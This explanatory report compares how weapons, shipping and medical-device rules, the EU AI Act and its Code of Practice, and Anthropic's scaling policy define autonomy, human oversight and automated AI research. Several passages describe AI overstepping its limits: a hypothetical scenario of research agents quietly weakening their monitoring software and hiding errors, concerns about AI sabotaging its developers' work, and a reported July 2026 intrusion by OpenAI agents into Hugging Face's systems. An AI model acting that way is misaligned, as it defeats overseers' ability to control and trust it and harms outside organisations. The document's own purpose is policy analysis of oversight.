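Under the directive, both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this phrase refers to wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require someone to approve each attack, though people often assume it does. A commander who understands a weapon's limits and sends it into a defined area for a defined time may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own targets.

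The US government deliberately left the standard open. In a 2018 white paper, it called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. The 2023 revision of the directive kept the wording. In its annotated copy of the directive, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations (CNAS, 2023).

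A flexible standard makes sense when it has to cover both a missile defence system that has seconds to react and a drone that has hours. But it also makes violations hard to identify, because an official can defend almost any arrangement as appropriate to its context. The directive compensates with more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.

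Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That phrase normally means that a person selects or approves each target. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

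### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

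In the first review, the officials check the design and plans to see whether the weapon leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. In the second, they look for evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. They must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

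Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

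The senior review therefore applies only to autonomous weapons, and not to all of them. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself may be more autonomous in practice than a drone that hunts vehicles, but only the drone needs the three signatures. The exemptions depend on what the weapon attacks, why, and whether a person can stop it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

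The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. It would therefore not cover an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks without human help.

An approval covers only the weapon that officials reviewed. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes still require testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, machine learning, for example, could change a weapon's operating state and require it to be evaluated again.

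### Pressure to revise the directive

The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review would let definitions keep up with the technology, but it would also make it easier for each administration to loosen them.

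The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on their own side.

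A Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 without public disclosure suggests where the policy might go. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. The doctrine also says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future.

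Congress has considered writing the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would codify the review and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and revert to manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang calls the Senate text's final passage uncertain. Of the Senate requirements, record-keeping would probably help investigators most, because they could check afterwards whether an operator or the software had selected a target.

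A harder problem is that the directive classifies individual weapons. If one AI system finds targets, another ranks them and a third assigns a missile to each, the missile may still count as semi-autonomous even though people do little of the selecting. A person formally chooses the target, but may do so by accepting a recommendation within seconds. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would match how armies are starting to use AI, but it would make the boundary of the system much harder to draw.

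The International Committee of the Red Cross also defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats have been working on a similar definition, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that states agreed on its basic elements in September 2026, ahead of a UN review conference scheduled for November. It also describes a Russian drone strike in July 2026 in which operators reportedly directed the drone to a petrol station, where its software appears to have picked out the propane tanks. Whether the drone selected its target under such a definition depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.

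### Where a ship's controllers are

In a scoping exercise completed in 2021, the IMO examined which of its treaties could apply to ships that operate with little or no human involvement. For the exercise, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | People on board | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers, ready to take control | The crew, with some automated and at times unsupervised functions |
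| 2 | Seafarers, available to take control | People at another location |
| 3 | None | People at another location |
| 4 | Not specified | The ship's operating system, which decides and acts by itself |

Degrees 1 to 3 differ mainly in where the ship is controlled from, and only degree 4 concerns who makes the decisions, so a higher degree does not always mean more automation. A barge that a person steers by radio, with no software making decisions, is at degree 3 if nobody is aboard. A container ship that plots its own course and avoids traffic while its officers rest nearby could be at degree 1. The IMO said that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one during a single voyage.

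Location was a sensible criterion for the scoping exercise because maritime treaties assume that a master and crew are aboard to keep a lookout, fight fires and help people in distress. Moving them ashore raises legal questions even if they still make every decision. Location is a much weaker indicator of whether anyone is exercising judgment, since an operator ashore may be steering one ship or glancing at a dozen.

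The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. During the drafting, the IMO moved away from classifying ships by the four degrees of autonomy and focused instead on how a ship performs individual functions, such as navigation or engine control, at each stage of the voyage. An owner has to describe the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, much like the operational design domain of a car, and a safe state to enter if it can't stay within them. This suits shipping better than a single grade because a vessel might cross the ocean under software control and take a crew aboard to enter port.

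In 2023, a joint working group of three IMO committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its mode of operation. The master does not have to be aboard but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Remote operators work from a control centre, which must give them enough information about the ship and its surroundings to do their job. The training and qualifications of remote operators were among the last matters the drafters had to settle.

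This arrangement ensures that somebody is always answerable, which the four degrees did not, but that person may not be paying attention. The driving studies found that people supervise poorly when they rarely have to act, and a master ashore doesn't feel the motion or hear the noise that might alert someone on the bridge. People supervising a ship usually have more time to react than drivers do, though the difference is smaller in a crowded strait. The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before making a mandatory version, which would enter into force in 2032 under its 2025 timetable.

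### Changes agreed before they happen

Regulators of medical software have to consider changes to the machine itself, as well as what a person does while it operates, which is the main question for weapons and ships. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a redesigned pump but is slow for software that could improve every few months as new data arrive.

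In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the changes, so a company can't get an inadequate device approved by promising to improve it.

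In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan for AI-enabled software contain three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. They must keep the device within its intended use.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It sets the performance that each change has to reach.
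- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The plan must also specify whether each change is automatic or manual. Software makes an automatic change by itself, while a manual change involves a person's input, review or decision. The FDA's guidance allows both, so a change can be permissible without human approval of each update. With an automatic update, though, the protocol's tests take the place of human review, and if they miss a type of error, nobody may notice before the new version reaches patients. The manufacturer must also explain whether an update will be the same everywhere or will adapt to each hospital, since local versions can diverge.

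In a hypothetical example similar to one in a 2019 FDA discussion paper, hospital software reads heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen and alerts nurses when a patient becomes unstable. It catches 90 per cent of these episodes but gives many false alarms. The approved plan allows the company to retrain the software on new data from the same kinds of sensor to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches at least 90 per cent of episodes in a specified test.

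The company retrains the software, which now gives a quarter fewer false alarms and catches 91 per cent of episodes. It can document the result and release the update without asking the FDA again. If the retrained software had caught only 88 per cent, it would have failed the protocol. The company could not then have released it under the plan, even if the plan covered that type of change and there were far fewer false alarms.

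The company then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. This may be more valuable than the first improvement, and the same retraining may have produced it. But nurses would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and the plan didn't include forecasts, so the company needs a new submission before it can market that function.

The FDA gives less weight to the size of a technical change than to whether the manufacturer described it in advance, tested it as promised and kept the device's purpose the same. This approach depends heavily on how well the manufacturer and the FDA choose the tests. For example, an update that helped most patients but harmed a small group could pass if the tests measured only the average result across all patients.

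### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, which include software that employers use to rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

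Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

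Suppose a provider plans for its hiring software to keep learning from new applications, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the provider adapts the software to recommend which employees to dismiss, the software's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. An employer that made this change itself could take on the provider's legal duties.

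The EU and the FDA thus both reward companies for deciding on changes before making them, but they differ in who checks those decisions. The FDA reviews a change control plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they can list permitted changes without prior approval from an outside body. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but providers have an incentive to describe their planned changes broadly. The Act also gives less detail than the FDA's guidance on the tests a planned change must pass.

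A separate part of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. This requirement applies whether or not the system changes, so a provider can't avoid a new assessment by having an employee approve an update that alters the system's purpose.

Rules on bounded change are attractive for self-improving AI systems because they let software alter itself without a person approving every step. They work best when the purpose is narrow and the manufacturer can predict what an improvement will look like, as with a hospital monitor, which has one job and a known measure of success. But a research system that searches for better ways to train AI is useful partly because nobody knows in advance what it will find, so a plan specific enough to constrain it might also rule out its most valuable results.

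## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. A model is the trained network, and a system is what a company builds by adding an interface, tools and other software to the model. The rule on substantial modification covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. A separate chapter covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many products. Developers build their research agents on these models, so this chapter is the part of the Act most relevant to AI research automation.

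### Autonomy without levels

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the Act never lists the levels. Recital 12 explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

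The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe systems ranging from those that people operate entirely by hand to those that run without human involvement. The Commission considers only the fully manual systems to have too little autonomy to meet the definition. A system has enough autonomy if it generates an output that no person controlled or exactly specified, even if a person typed in the request.

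A spam filter and an agent that runs training experiments overnight can therefore both meet the condition. On SAE's driving scale, it would only separate Level 0 from the levels above it. That is reasonable for determining whether the Act can apply to a piece of software, but regulators can't use it to identify when AI has taken over a research programme. The Commission advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they design human oversight, but it does not define those levels.

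Under the same article, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it can change its behaviour by learning while in use. The word "may" makes this ability optional, so self-improvement doesn't decide whether something is an AI system either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

### How a model comes to have "systemic risk"

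The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the threshold. Recital 111 also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, but it does not mention experiments that research agents might run to find a better training method.

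A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs well in advance, the notice can come before training ends. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission can reject this argument. It can also change the threshold, which in July 2025 covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

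The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act gives seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the results of capability tests;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses there have registered to use it;
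- the number of registered end users.

The annex lists autonomy under capability tests, along with the tools the model can use and its ability to learn new tasks. It sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't specify how much weight to give it. It also mixes what a model is able to do with what it is permitted to do, since a model's access to tools depends partly on what its owner connects it to.

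Recital 110 comes closer to describing recursive self-improvement, since it lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also treats autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect the risk. The recital does not require the process to happen without people, so a model that helped engineers train its successor could raise the concern. This would support an argument for designating the model, but designation would not be automatic.

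A powerful model can also fall outside the class because of what it produces. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the current rules do not seem to cover ESM3, a protein-design model, despite its potential for misuse in biology, because the Act is ambiguous and the European Commission reads it narrowly. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose: its training used more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A specialised model that only designed neural networks could fail this test however much it accelerated AI research. For now the gap is mostly theoretical, because leading research agents use language models.

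### Loss of control and automated research in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

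Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes listed in the Code include self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models. The Code therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of harm and does not define a threshold that developers must not cross.

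An appendix separately lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. The provider must consider these capabilities when it looks for risks, but a model isn't unacceptable just because it has them. That seems right, since the danger also depends on what the provider lets the model do. These capabilities could also make other dangers arrive sooner, for example by helping a provider build a model with much stronger hacking skills before it has prepared safeguards.

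Under the Code, providers decide how much research automation is too much. For each of the four mandatory risks, a provider must define "systemic risk tiers" based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. Providers may also base the tiers on other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive people. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for companies following the Code, also sets out the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when the company may reach the next one.

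### From risk identification to the decision to proceed

Suppose a Californian company with an office in Dublin is using well over 10^25 operations to train a model and intends to sell access to it in the EU. The company notifies the Commission and writes a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers and when during training it will run quick tests.

The company starts by identifying risks. It has to include loss of control, so it writes a scenario in which agents based on the model do research inside the company and gradually weaken the monitoring software meant to catch their mistakes. Nobody notices until the agents have helped train another model with the same flaw.

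Next, the company analyses how likely and severe this would be. Its staff give the model research tasks, with good tools and enough computing power to show what it can do, and check whether it hides errors or evades monitoring. The Code generally also calls for testing by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

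The company's framework has three tiers for this risk. At tier 1, the model completes research tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day. At tier 2, it completes projects that would take a month. At tier 3, it can replace a research team. The model succeeds at most of the one-day tasks and at a few of the month-long ones, so the company provisionally places it in tier 1.

The Code requires a safety margin for weak tests and for improvements after testing, so a provisional grade isn't enough. With better instructions and more attempts, the model finishes half of the month-long projects, and the company now treats it as tier 2. For that tier, the company's framework requires a log of every agent action, limits on computing power and human approval before a large training run. These safeguards are missing, so the company judges the risk unacceptable.

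The provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with "development", sale or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. An unacceptable risk should therefore stop further training or internal use of a model that the Code covers, as well as its sale.

The company reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.1 requires this report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the company must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI. These disclosures could help the AI Office see whether the company delegates work to AI agents, but a high-level description may not show how much work the agents do or how carefully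 people check it.

A rival with the same model could decide that tier 2 starts only when a model can replace an entire research team. Its model would then stay in tier 1 and need no extra safeguards. As under J3016, the company that makes the product also classifies it. The Code limits this freedom by requiring the rival to justify its tiers to the AI Office, but the office has no common scale for showing that they are too lenient.

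The AI Office has begun to narrow some of this discretion. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on a July 2026 meeting with signatories about "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let a developer judge its model by how much danger it adds beyond models already available. The AI Office wants companies to rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. It also expects risk assessments to take into account how people use a model, which could reveal automated research that pre-release testing missed.

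### Models used only inside the company

Now suppose the company trains a stronger model and never releases it, but researchers in Dublin and California use it as an agent to design its successor. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act applies to such internal use. The answer depends on the meaning of "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

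The Act covers a general-purpose model only after a company has placed it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It also covers AI systems once they have been either placed on the market or put into service. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, which can include the company's own use in the EU.

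This makes the agent in Dublin easier to cover as a system than as a model, but covering it as a system would achieve little by itself, because AI research is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and the duties on loss of control apply to providers of systemic-risk models. A regulator who wanted a risk assessment would have to show that the company had placed the underlying model on the market, even though it had not sold the model to anyone.

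Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The Dublin agent is a system because it combines the model with tools and access to the company's computers, and the company has supplied it for its own use in the EU.

The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the company's model appears too powerful to qualify. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), likewise makes the exception depend on the type of model as well as on how the company uses it. The company's use may also fail to qualify, because designing its next product seems fairly essential to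 its business.

Other Commission guidance supports some coverage of internal use. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which range from selling access online to using the model for internal processes. Pistillo argues from the Act's purpose that covering internal systems only when they contain weaker, specialised models would leave out the systems most likely to cause widespread harm.

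The company's best reply is that Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this describes a model that does AI research in-house and has never been sold. The company could add that "market" ordinarily implies supplying something to somebody else. It could also point out that Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but covers general-purpose models only if they are placed on the market.

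The exclusion ends when the company places the model on the market, and Recital 97 counts building the model into a working internal system as doing so. The dispute is over how much legal weight the recital carries, because the Court of Justice allows a recital to clarify an article but not to override it. A judge could therefore use Recital 97 to bring the model under the rules only if they found the articles ambiguous.

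Article 2(8) helps the company less than it seems to. It exempts research, testing and development activity *regarding* a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets this as covering work that people do on the model, such as training and testing it, but not research the model does after staff start using it. On that reading, the exemption would cover the months of development and end when the agent started work in Dublin.

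Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that the company trained only to do AI research might qualify, but a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not, because it has more than one purpose.

The argument then depends on the meaning of "scientific", which the Act doesn't define, although Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which treats scientific work as small in scale and done under controlled conditions, and product-oriented work as aimed at developing a product or process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific. Getting more work out of the chips that train commercial models would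 be product-oriented, as would most work on a commercial successor.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous, and EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work. A discovery can also change categories. For example, an agent might invent a new way for networks to learn as an academic exercise, and the company might build its next product on it a year later.

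The agent's location could keep it outside the Act more easily than any of these exemptions. If the company kept its Dublin office out of the project and ran the agent only in California, it would be hard to argue that the company had supplied anything for use in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it could still apply if the agent sent research results to Dublin. Once the company sold the successor in Europe, one could also argue that the successor was itself the agent's output, but this stretches the term "output", since the Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

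Coverage is clearer when the company intends to release the model later. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at its large pre-training run. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout that lifecycle, so they must assess a covered model before release, including while employees use it. This period can be long. Pistillo points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Even then, the AI Office may receive the full report only around the time of release, after the model has helped to build something else.

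The case for covering the Dublin agent is fairly strong, though weaker than an explicit rule would be, because its users are in the EU, its purpose is commercial, and both the recital and the Commission's guidance treat systemic-risk models more strictly. The company could probably avoid the duties by keeping its most advanced research model outside the EU, even if it later sold the results in the EU.

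The issue became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. The incident also shows that a model can harm outsiders without being released, which weakens the practical case for applying the rules only once a company sells it.

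### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

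In an evaluation, the AI Office can access the model through an online connection or, if necessary, its source code. It could use this access to test whether a model can carry out research on its own, but it would need internal records to learn whether the company has handed research over to the model. Its capacity is also limited, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

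The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Some concerned security, independent testing and monitoring after release, including protection against risks from AI itself. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

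Neither account mentions a question about automated AI research, though the security questions may touch on it, since an agent with access to a company's code and models is also a possible insider threat. The Commission does not appear to have announced any enforcement action on the subject, and a request for information does not mean it has found that a company broke the law.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the Act's ability to keep up. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Her response addresses concerns about models headed for the market better than concerns about models that never reach it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism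 within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and urged regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

A dispute over internal use would probably begin when the AI Office requested documents about an unreleased model. The company could refuse, arguing that the Act doesn't apply, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide. But the AI Office first has to know that the model exists. The whistleblower channel it has opened may be its best source on unreported models, since the people who work with a model could describe both what it can do and how much research it has taken over.

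## Developers' own thresholds for automated AI research and the state laws that refer to them

The EU's Code of Practice lets each provider define its own risk tiers, which AI companies had already begun to do voluntarily. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework, a document that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains what the company will do if its models reach them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and all three companies now have thresholds for automated AI research. California, New York and Illinois have since required large developers to have such frameworks, so a company's own definition of a dangerous degree of automation can affect its legal duties.

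### From a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic's first framework had no threshold for AI research. Its main test of autonomy was whether a model could survive and spread by itself, for example by copying itself to other computers and earning the money to pay for them.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a threshold for automated AI research. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with more efficient ways of using it. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, AI R&D-4 for automating the researcher's work and AI R&D-5 for accelerating effective scaling.

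AI R&D-4 was a capability threshold tied to a particular job, while AI R&D-5 was an acceleration threshold with a fixed baseline, the average rate of effective scaling from 2018 to 2024. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

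By early 2026, the junior-researcher test had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the test in version 3.0 of its policy.

The timing suggests that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to reach. In the company's defence, the new policy still covers the main worry behind the old threshold, which was that AI systems doing research might sabotage the company's work. It does so through a category for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning systems that a company relies on heavily and that have enough access to tamper with how it trains their successors. This is partly a delegation threshold, because it depends on how the company uses its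 AI, but it is vaguer than the old standard of a junior researcher's job, and outsiders would find it harder to tell when Anthropic had reached it.

Version 3.0 kept the acceleration test and described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A company could double its researchers' productivity without doubling that pace, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

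### Anthropic's current test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It gives two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

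The replacement test is a capability threshold, so Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone. The acceleration test has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

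The policy has replaced its 2018–2024 baseline with two others. The current pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models.

"Double" here means two normal years of progress in one year. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold one.

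The July revision also specifies that AI does not meet the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI made up the loss, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic says it excludes this case because the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway progress.

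That is a reasonable choice for a company worried about speed, but it means Anthropic could hand most of its research to AI without meeting the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady and the models couldn't yet replace the whole research staff. The vaguer category for misaligned systems would have to cover that case.

### What follows when Anthropic meets it

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development proceeds.

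Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and stronger internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. It also includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems. Under the stricter recommendations for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not steal its models, and that neither insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe.

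Anthropic promises to delay development in only two cases. If it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay until it either lost its lead or could make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make such an argument, it would delay if necessary to match their safeguards. Neither condition would apply in a close race between companies that distrust each other. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

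Some duties in Anthropic's policy cover models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report must cover any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically included. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

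### The determinations of 2026

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

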